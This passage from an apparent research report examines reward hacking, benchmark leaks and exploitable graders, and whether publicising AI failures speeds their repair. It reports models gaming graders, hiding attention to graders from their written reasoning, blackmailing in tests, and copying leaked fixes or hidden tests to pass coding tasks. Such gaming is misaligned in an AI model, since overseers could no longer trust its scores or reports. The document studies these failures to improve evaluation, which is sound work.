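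The 9% shows why a patch can look more successful than it is. The later version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and an observer who saw only that result would have called it honest. If a developer starts to penalise a known hack, a model that aims to do what its user intended and a model that aims for a high score and expects the grader to check will both stop using it. Training can't easily favour the first model over the second because they behave identically in training, but they may behave differently later on a task that nobody checks.

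In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an open-weight OpenAI model with a copy trained on reward hacking. The original model's behaviour shifted by an average of 33 percentage points depending on what it believed the grader preferred, and the copy's shifted by 86. Training on hacks may therefore make a model more sensitive to graders' preferences in general, and closing the original loophole might not undo that.

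These results come from one line of models that had no safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. The effect also varied between tasks. But the results suggest that the cause of reward hacking can grow stronger during training even when a developer removes individual hacks.

### The case for treating the cause

Developers have two main responses. They can improve the training environments so that real work scores better than any shortcut, as a potential-based reward does for the boat. They can also train the model more broadly in how to behave, so that it does the intended work even when a shortcut would score better.

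The best evidence that broader training helps comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They traced Claude 4's misconduct mainly to a gap in its safety training, most of which was ordinary conversation in which the model didn't act as an agent. Adding tools to some of the training environments substantially reduced misconduct, even though the tools were useless for the task. They also trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

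Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that teaching a model about its intended principles before its usual alignment training could substantially reduce misconduct. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which principles they had been taught first. This supports the idea that a developer can influence how a model behaves in situations its training examples don't cover.

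It is less clear that these methods stop reward hacking, since both studies measured other kinds of misconduct. Still, *Why do models task game* found that models that cheated more as agents also tended to invent more answers to impossible questions. If both behaviors come from a general tendency to bluff, broader training might reduce both. But the correlation could also come from differences between developers, because a company that works hard on one problem may work hard on the other.

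Another method, called inoculation prompting, uses training instructions that allow a hack the grader rewards, so the model is less likely to learn that success requires disobeying its instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy, because the training can still have unwanted effects elsewhere.

The low hacking rates of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models fit the developers' case, and the gap between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 on the same honeypot is a good sign. But when Anthropic tested the earlier Fable 5, it found that the model paid more attention to graders as training went on, sometimes without mentioning them in its written reasoning. The model's internal activity also differed between environments that were easier and harder to hack. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern that represented the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward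 in training. At least some of its success in training therefore depended on keeping track of the grader.

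## What happens to a benchmark after its weaknesses become public?

A benchmark can expose weaknesses in models, or it can have faults itself, such as leaked answers or bad grading. Weaknesses in models have recently disappeared fast. On three very hard benchmarks, the best score rose from 5% or less to over 95% within 18 months, though one of those scores required a set-up adapted to the model. Faults in benchmarks have lasted longer. The best-known coding benchmark stopped being useful in 2026, and the replacement OpenAI recommended had the same leak. Even after the replacement's makers repaired it, an outside audit found weak tests.

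### From almost nothing to almost 100%

ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 come from ARC Prize, a foundation that designs puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and the score depends partly on how many moves the player takes. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks to solve.

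| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 37.6% (December 2025), 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Under 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026), 70.3% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | – | 99.9% (September 2026), 100% (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

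ARC Prize's *Results* reports the 95.8% and 100%, both for GPT-6.2. The 97.6% comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure, in November. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was sudden. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, less than two months before GPT-6 Astra came out.

The two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups differ in what the model can remember. With the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. At a low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard set-up and 98.0% with the adapted one. Its remaining weakness therefore seems to lie more in keeping track of what it has worked out than in working out the rules of a new game.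 ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage with the standard set-up, and by that measure the weakness has shrunk but still exists.

Not every developer has caught up. Grok 4.7 scored 10% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored under 3% in November. ARC Prize warns against reading too much into the top scores, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

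FrontierMath's scores are harder to compare because Epoch AI changed the test between evaluations. In May 2026, it warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems across all four tiers and removed another 12, so the changes affected 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

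On the old version, even a mathematician who solved every problem correctly might have been marked wrong on as many as 19 of the 50. That hardly affects the July 2025 score of 5%, which is far below the limit this would set. But it could have made a score like 97.6% (40 of the 41 remaining private problems) impossible. Models had to improve a great deal to saturate Tier 4, and Epoch AI probably had to repair the test as well.

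### Testing the ability with new questions

Researchers can test whether a high score comes from skill or from leaked answers by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing a model's scores on the old and new sets. This is like checking a market anomaly on data from after the original study, except that a model can take both tests on the same day. An economist has to wait for new data, and the market may change in the meantime.

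Suppose a model scores 90% on a public test of 1,000 arithmetic questions and 81% on 1,000 new ones. Some or all of the 9-point drop may be because the new questions are harder. Another model, trained before the test was published, scores 85% on the old questions and 83% on the new ones, which suggests that the new set is about 2 points harder. The other 7 points of the first model's drop probably reflect exposure to the old test. The standard error on those 7 points is about 2.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 41 questions in each set, as in Tier 4, the standard error would be about 11 points, and chance could easily produce a 7-point difference.

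In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, used this method on GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems. They wrote a matched set of new problems, GSM1k. Some families of models did clearly worse on GSM1k, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of having memorised GSM8K.

Comparisons on more recent models are less exact. One is possible on FrontierMath because OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to only part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how GPT-5.4 Pro did on each part:

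| Problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. If training on the accessible problems had inflated the scores, the Tier 4 result should have been the reverse. This is mildly reassuring, but the Tier 4 comparison covers only 48 problems, and the two parts may not be equally hard.

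GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Because the model might have learned about old vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the new set isn't a matched copy of the original and OpenAI notes that some of its vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

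Comparing two models on the new set avoids this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on that set, or 11.5% when OpenAI loosened a limit that had held it back. Astra scored much higher on the same recent vulnerabilities, so at least part of its improvement was probably real.

The surest way to avoid leaked answers is to ask questions that nobody has answered. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly completed Tier 4, scored 3%. The Erdős problems are far harder, so this result doesn't cast doubt on the Tier 4 score.

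This protection doesn't last either. Epoch AI reports that people and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68 problems. Every model it had evaluated by late October 2026 had a knowledge cutoff before the first of those solutions, but later models could be trained on them.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects. Each fix is checked with hidden tests taken from the project's own repair. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three experts on each. In August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, and this corrected version became a standard measure of coding ability.

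By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the bug report never mentioned, such as a particular function name, while others checked for extra features that the description had left out.

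That comes to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models scored almost that high.

A model could exceed that limit if it had seen leaked answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. The leaks and the unfair tests made each other worse, because a model that remembers the answer can pass an unfair test that would fail a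 model working only from the description.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI's audit concentrated on tests that rejected correct fixes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for tests that accepted wrong ones. An AI model tried to write fixes that passed the tests without solving the problem, and Rajan ran them to check that they behaved differently from the original fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks (22%), and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 58%. The rates were 8% and 22% when Rajan counted only differences in cases that the bug report describes.

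Both attackers faced the same tests. A benchmark can therefore look more exploitable over time without anyone changing it, because better models find more of its faults.

### The successor had the same leak

In its February statement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, mostly in the same ways as before, and withdraws the recommendation.

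SWE-bench Pro also repeated an older mistake. Each task gives the model a copy of a software project from before the repair. In SWE-bench, some copies also contained the project's later history, including the correct fix. SWE-bench's maintainers removed that history, but the same leak turned up in SWE-bench Pro. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Scale AI, acknowledge this in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

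Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how much leaks like this affected scores. Jain works at Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool and promotes its own benchmark. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. In 57% of them, the model had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had taken it from the project's history. Jain then closed off both sources and ran the same tasks again:

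| Model | Score with the sources open | Score with them closed | Fall, as a share of the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 16% |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% | 28% |

One advantage of this test over a matched copy is that the questions are identical, so they can't have become harder. Blocking the web could also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation, but the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so this effect was probably small. The test doesn't measure how much a model relies on answers memorised in training, because network restrictions can't remove them.

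The open score was suspiciously high in any case. By OpenAI's figures, roughly a quarter of the tasks had faults that would tend to get correct fixes marked wrong, so 87% should have been hard to reach legitimately.

Newer models made more use of the leaks for a while. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined passing attempts on SWE-bench Pro for evidence of deliberate cheating. They counted a task if any of a model's passing attempts had cheated:

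| Developer | Older model | Next model compared | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The sharp fall at the end may not mean that the newest models cheat less. Luo and colleagues, who also work at Scale AI, don't attribute it to better alignment, and they warn that conditions differed between models, including whether they could access the project's history and the web.

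### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released a repaired version, SWE-bench Pro V2. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults that AI auditors had flagged. Together with a final review of the whole set, this led to 391 repaired tasks and 89 removed ones, about two-thirds of the original 731. The counts below classify each task by its main fault:

| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
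|---|---|---|
| The grading software or its surroundings could decide the result | 228 | 19 |
| The tests required something the instructions didn't mention | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instructions contradicted the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests were too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

When an engineer rewrote the instructions for a task that an auditor had flagged, a second engineer who had never seen the task tried to solve it from the new text alone. Dan and colleagues kept the rewrite only if that solution passed. They also deleted the later project history and cut off web access. They began grading each fix in a fresh copy of the project so that a model couldn't tamper with the grading software.

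The new version was nearly saturated when it was released. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. Removing the faults had raised the highest score a system could legitimately earn, and the leading models were already good enough to reach it. Dan and colleagues also published a subset of 51 hard tasks that separates the systems better, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%.

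Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, and 23 accepted a wrong fix. The way Dan and colleagues looked for faults may explain why so many remained. One of their two final audits compared instructions with tests without running anything. The other studied failed attempts, which can reveal a test that rejects correct work but not one that accepts wrong work. Their engineers also wrote almost no new tests, so they usually removed a task when they noticed its tests were too weak.

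Closing a leak can be just as incomplete. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task in which a repair stopped the model from getting the answer from the project's history. The old exploit failed when they replayed it, so the task looked fixed. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and a model read it in one of seven fresh attempts. New attempts stayed clean only after they removed the copy. This was displacement within a single task, which replaying the old exploit couldn't have revealed.

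### Audits of other agent benchmarks

In two larger audits in 2026, researchers tried to cheat on benchmarks for AI agents. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass 1,968 tasks without doing the work. The models saw only the task descriptions and succeeded on 323 (16%), including 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a popular test of command-line work.

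Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool that studies a benchmark's code and then writes an exploit. It found 219 flaws in 10 benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them, including Terminal-Bench, without solving any tasks. It did far better on Terminal-Bench than Zhong and colleagues' models because it looked for faults in the overall design, such as a model and its grader sharing a computer, and one such fault can make every task exploitable.

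Both teams also tested repairs. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent patch each benchmark against the exploit they had found, and nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when they used their tool to search for new exploits, only four of the patches had cut its success by more than half. On those four benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on two of them. The researchers think maintainers would have to redesign the others, including SWE-bench Verified.

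Zhong and colleagues automated a similar cycle, in which one AI agent attacks the grader, a second repairs it, and a third checks that legitimate solutions still pass. On KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, the success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%, probably because each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests, while the KernelBench tasks they used share one grader, so one repair protects them all.

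The researchers wrote these patches themselves, and the patches won't affect published scores unless a benchmark's maintainers adopt them. Models also don't necessarily exploit a vulnerable task in ordinary use. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan's attacks worked on 9 of 112 tasks, but an AI reviewer judged only 12 of 1,344 passing fixes on the public leaderboard to be wrong. The web leak in SWE-bench Pro distorted scores more because models could use it without anyone telling them to cheat.

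Finding weak tests has become cheap. Rajan's checks on SWE-bench Verified cost about $14 in model fees. Repairing the tests automatically is much harder. Of the new tests that an AI model wrote to block wrong fixes, 62% also rejected the original, correct fix. An AI judge classified seven tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one task was.

### Do the replacements do better?

Some newer benchmarks seem harder to exploit. Rajan's attacks worked on 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and on none of 61 in Terminal-Bench-Science, whereas Zhong and colleagues had found 13 of 89 tasks exploitable in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The two studies used different attackers, so the difference in method may explain part of the improvement. Terminal-Bench 2.1, an intermediate version, repaired problems in about 30% of the tasks but fixed none of the four wrong passes that Rajan found in version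 2.

Newer benchmarks also leave models more room to improve. In OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, the best scores were 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 53.5% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, from the coding company Cognition. In October, Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. If the grading is reliable, this standard could catch a fix that passes the tests but is wrong.

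Each replacement interrupts the record of progress, because scores on the old and new tests can't be compared directly. A benchmark's name may not be enough to identify which version a score comes from. Besides the original SWE-bench Pro and V2, another team has released SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which repairs 102 tasks and blocks some of the leaks. When that team blocked those leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes, according to Dan and colleagues.

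OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, instead of adapting public bug reports. Keeping those tasks private would also help. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports top scores only on question sets it keeps private, to reduce the risk of leaks. But privacy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Epoch AI kept all but 12 of FrontierMath's 350 problems private, and 42% of the problems needed correction or removal. SWE-bench Pro's tasks were public, so several teams could find its faults, but models could also find the answers.

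## How much of the improvement is due to disclosure?

If a failure disappears after publication, the publication may have prompted a repair, or the failure may have disappeared anyway as models improved. Suppose researchers report in January that a trick question fools a model 80% of the time, and by December it fools the developer's newest model only 30% of the time. These measurements show only the combined effect of disclosure and general progress, so they are equally consistent with disclosure having caused all 50 points of the drop, 20 points or none. Measuring more disclosed failures would give a more precise estimate of the combined effect but would not separate the two causes.

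Economists face the same difficulty because trading became cheaper at about the time many anomalies became public. To separate the two effects, researchers need a comparison group that was affected by general progress but not by disclosure.

### An audit that named some companies

The closest thing to a controlled test concerns software that classifies a face as male or female. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, on a set of faces fairly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three products had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women. The study, *Gender Shades*, named the companies when it came out in February 2018.

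Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit hadn't covered, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference in error rate between the groups that each product classified worst and best:

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
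| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 points |

In 2018, the named companies had an average error rate of 2.2%, compared with 7.6% for the other two, Amazon and Kairos, which performed much as the named companies had a year earlier. IBM and Microsoft also referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which is direct evidence that it influenced them.

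Error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points on darker-skinned women, but by at most 0.3 points on lighter-skinned men. This, too, suggests that disclosure contributed, but a general improvement would also have helped darker-skinned women most, because the products already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

The main weakness is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Amazon's error rate might have been twice as high then as it was in 2018, and Raji and Buolamwini accept that they can't tell from their data how fast either company improved. The sample is also only five companies. There are ten ways to pick three of them, so even if naming had no effect, the three named companies would have the three lowest error rates one time in ten.

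The researchers also did not assign companies to the two groups at random. The original auditors chose products partly for their market share. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after its sales to police forces came to light, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the audit. Kairos's response shows that companies not named in the audit could read the findings too. The comparison is therefore a better test of the effect of naming a company than of the effect of publishing a failure.

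The timing also makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement is due to public disclosure. The auditors sent the three companies their results privately in December 2017, about seven weeks before the first press coverage. IBM had a new version ready in time for Buolamwini to present its results alongside the study, so at least one repair began before the public knew of the failure.

The new versions improved on the task in the audit, but they may not have improved on others. In 2019, NIST examined 189 algorithms, mostly from other companies, that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces. Long-term follow-up is also limited because IBM withdrew its face-recognition products in 2020.

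### Whether publicity speeds up software patches

Conventional software offers far more cases. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang studied American vulnerability records from 2001 to 2003 and concluded that public disclosure makes vendors release patches faster. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) independently reanalyzes the data they released.

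In Shape of Code's reanalysis, which adjusts for severity, year and type of vendor, vendors took an estimated 35% longer on average to patch vulnerabilities disclosed privately than those disclosed publicly. The difference was about 90% for minor vulnerabilities and 13% for severe ones. Without these adjustments, the publicly disclosed vulnerabilities went unpatched for longer. Shape of Code suggests this is because finders tended to report the most dangerous vulnerabilities privately, and vendors fixed dangerous ones first.

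However, the direction of that estimate is doubtful. The statistical model predicts the rate at which vendors release patches, and private disclosure has a positive coefficient. That should mean faster patches after private disclosure, so either the variable's label or the conclusion is reversed. The model also explained only about 15% of the variation.

Comparing how quickly developers fix publicly and privately reported AI failures can mislead, because the two groups may differ in severity. Researchers who find a jailbreak involving chemical weapons may report it under a non-disclosure agreement, while someone who gets a chatbot to swear can post it on X. If developers fix the first within days and ignore the second, publicity will appear to slow repairs.

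### A bet on image generators

For some failures, general progress is a more likely cause of the improvement than disclosure. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a $100 bet he made with a reader in June 2022. Image generators at the time could draw every object in a description but often mixed up the relationships between the objects. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they might put the lipstick on the astronaut.

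The two agreed on five prompts of this kind, and Alexander published them. A model would pass a prompt if at least one of ten images got every detail right. He needed a model to pass three of the five by June 2025:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen (Google) | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (Google) | 3 |
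| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o (OpenAI) | 5 |

The scores depend on who judged. Alexander declared victory in September 2022 after counting three passes, but professional evaluators allowed only one. The December 2024 score is his own count. The agreed judge, the writer Gwern, accepted the final result.

Two companies' models improved gradually over three years, and the last model also matched the requested artistic styles much better. That looks more like general progress than a patch for five prompts on a blog. But the prompts were public the whole time, so developers could have trained on them. For this reason, a commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected that well-known examples are a poor test of general ability. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won on the specific terms but disputed that AI had mastered the underlying skill.

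Alexander tried a new prompt, in which a lipstick-wearing fox holds a basketball and reads a newspaper while a raven on its shoulder holds a key. ChatGPT 4o couldn't get it quite right. But the new scene was much more complicated than any of the original five, so this failure doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on them. A fair check would have used new prompts of the same difficulty.

Newer models can handle scenes of about that complexity. In April 2026, Willison (2026) shared an image from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle away from a police car. The pelican on a bicycle was already a well-known test, but the rest was new. A single image that someone chose to post doesn't show how often the model succeeds. But training on Alexander's prompts can't easily explain it, so general progress probably accounts for most of the improvement.

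### Famous questions and fresh ones

New questions, like those GSM1k used for arithmetic, can help show whether a model improved because it acquired the missing skill or only because it learned the famous example.

For a long time, even leading models answered that "strawberry" contains two Rs. The usual explanation is that models read tokens instead of letters, so they have to learn the spelling of each token indirectly. In January 2026, Rabe, Clymo and Dong reported in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that many models had improved on the strawberry question, but that recent models still made mistakes on small variations of it. Training on the published example would produce this pattern.

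A model can also get an answer right by luck. Rabe and colleagues built two small models and gave one of them extra information about how each token is spelled. That model correctly counted three Rs in "strawberry", while the other counted two. On 2,450 other counting questions, the model with the spelling information was right only 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the other. Testing it only on "strawberry" would have overstated its ability to count.

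*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) gives a reason to expect such accidents. Small Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" to letter-counting questions regardless of the word, and small Llama models spread their answers almost evenly, as if guessing. These are small open models, so the results are a poor guide to how well the leading models of late 2026 count letters.

A newer example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. The question spread online in early 2026, and Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* found that only 11 of the 53 models got it right on a single try. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, the tester, felix089, reports then asking each model ten more times. Only five were right consistently, and GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

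Later tests of the same question are hard to compare with that baseline, because success depends heavily on the surrounding instructions. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times in each of six set-ups, and the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Adding only instructions to reason through the situation and the task before answering raised it from 0% to 85%. On the next version, Sonnet 4.6, similar instructions worked 100 times out of 100. But when they were part of a longer prompt of the kind commercial products use, the model succeeded at most 30% of the time, according to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026).

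Products also change between tests. chorrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* repeated the question in May 2026, after several companies had replaced models or changed their reasoning settings. For Microsoft's Copilot, the tester had to add instructions not to search the web or the user's files. Any of these changes could have caused a different answer in May.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, took the more useful step of writing 1,145 new questions with the same kind of trap. One involves carrying water in a slotted spoon, and another refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. These are the shares of questions on which some of the 12 models noticed the problem and declined to carry on regardless:

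| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 54.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | 41.2% (GPT-5.4) | 45.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| DeepSeek | 23.8% (R1) | 14.4% (V4-Pro) |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's improvements can't come from memorising the viral question, because the test questions were different, but training on similar puzzles could have contributed. DeepSeek's result shows that newer models don't always do better.

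The percentages aren't everyday failure rates, because Wu and colleagues kept a question only if a strong model got it wrong, and rewrote the others. They also found that models usually got the relevant fact right when asked about it separately, so the models failed because they didn't routinely check it.

A puzzle's fame can even cause models to fail on variations of it. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) turned 25 well-known puzzles into 149 altered versions with different answers. Leading models of the time were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the altered versions, often because they repeated the famous solution. Similarly, a model trained to answer "three" whenever someone mentions strawberries and Rs may still answer "three" when the user's misspelling changes the number of Rs.

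### A study that could separate the two

An AI version of the three-window finance test would also need a comparison group. Suppose a team uses one search method to find 200 techniques that make models fail, then publishes a random 100 and withholds the rest for a year. Because the split is random, the two groups should be similar in severity, novelty and ease of repair.

The team would test both groups on dated versions of the same models, with the same settings, the same number of tries and one fixed judge. It would save all responses so that others could rescore them. IBM's repeat of the face test shows why the scoring has to stay fixed. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

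The study would also need to test new variants of each technique, because otherwise a model that blocks only the published prompt could be counted as fixed. *PatchBench* (2026) shows one way to do this for jailbreaks. It pairs each harmful prompt with 29 related ones, of which 19 keep the harmful request but change the wording, language, punctuation or spelling. The other 10 are harmless and are used to check whether a patch has made the model refuse too much.

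Here is how the calculation would work with invented success rates:

| Group | Original experiment | Just before publication | A year after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 published techniques | 70% | 60% | 25% |
| 100 techniques held back | 69% | 58% | 43% |

Both groups lose about ten points before anything is published, from luck in the original results and from early progress. That similarity is reassuring, because the method assumes that the groups would have continued to change in parallel without publication. Afterwards, the published techniques lose 35 points and the others lose 15. The estimated effect of publication is the difference between those two changes, which is why economists call the method difference-in-differences:

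effect = (25 − 60) − (43 − 58) = −35 + 15 = −20 points

In this example, publication accounts for 20 of the 35 points, or 57%, and general progress accounts for the rest. A before-and-after study would have attributed all 35 points to publication.

The estimate also needs a margin of error. Suppose the change in success rate varies between techniques with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 100 independent techniques in each group, the standard error of the estimate is about 3.5 points, so an effect of 20 points would be easy to distinguish from chance. But one patch often blocks a whole family of techniques. If each group consisted of ten families, and success rates within each family changed together, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the same effect could be due to chance. Adding more variants of the same attacks wouldn't reduce the error much.

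*CleanScore* (2026) applies a similar method to contamination. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on 100 benchmark questions and left another 100 untouched. Scores also rose by one to seven points on separate sets of questions that they had never leaked, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted that rise as an effect of the leak. In another experiment, they required the method to detect an improvement of at least five points on the exact wording they had leaked. It found a 22-point fall, so the experiment failed the check. A study of disclosure would need a similar check, for example on a few techniques that a developer is known to have blocked.

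### What would bias the result

Few teams have 200 new techniques to experiment with. An easier study would compare previously disclosed techniques with ones that testers had kept confidential, but it would lose the protection of random assignment.

Private repairs could then make disclosure look much less effective than it was. Suppose that, in the invented example, developers had learned of 30 of the 100 techniques through private reports and completely blocked them before publication. The average success rate just before publication would be 42% instead of 60%. If it still ended at 25%, the estimated effect would shrink from 20 points to 2, even though private disclosure had worked very well. Researchers would need to record when each technique was privately reported and when it was published, and measure from the earlier date.

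Selecting striking failures has the opposite effect, because luck tends to inflate their original success rates. If researchers used the published figure of 70% as the baseline for the disclosed techniques but a new measurement of 58% for the others, the estimated effect would rise from 20 points to 30. Choosing cases by how much they later improved would be just as misleading. For 25 questions that a model had begun to get right on the leaked wording, *CleanScore* found a rise of 40 points on fresh wordings, but calls that estimate only "apparently sharp". Striking failures may also get fixed sooner because they embarrass the developer, so the comparison group would have to be equally embarrassing.

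Even random assignment can't stop one group from affecting the other. A classifier trained on a published jailbreak may also block similar ones that the team has held back, which would make publication look less effective than it was. The comparison of published anomalies with unpublished ratios in finance had the same problem. Testing a secret technique on a company's own service can reveal the technique to the company. The team could avoid this by running open-weight models on its own computers, but then it wouldn't be testing the filters that protect commercial products.

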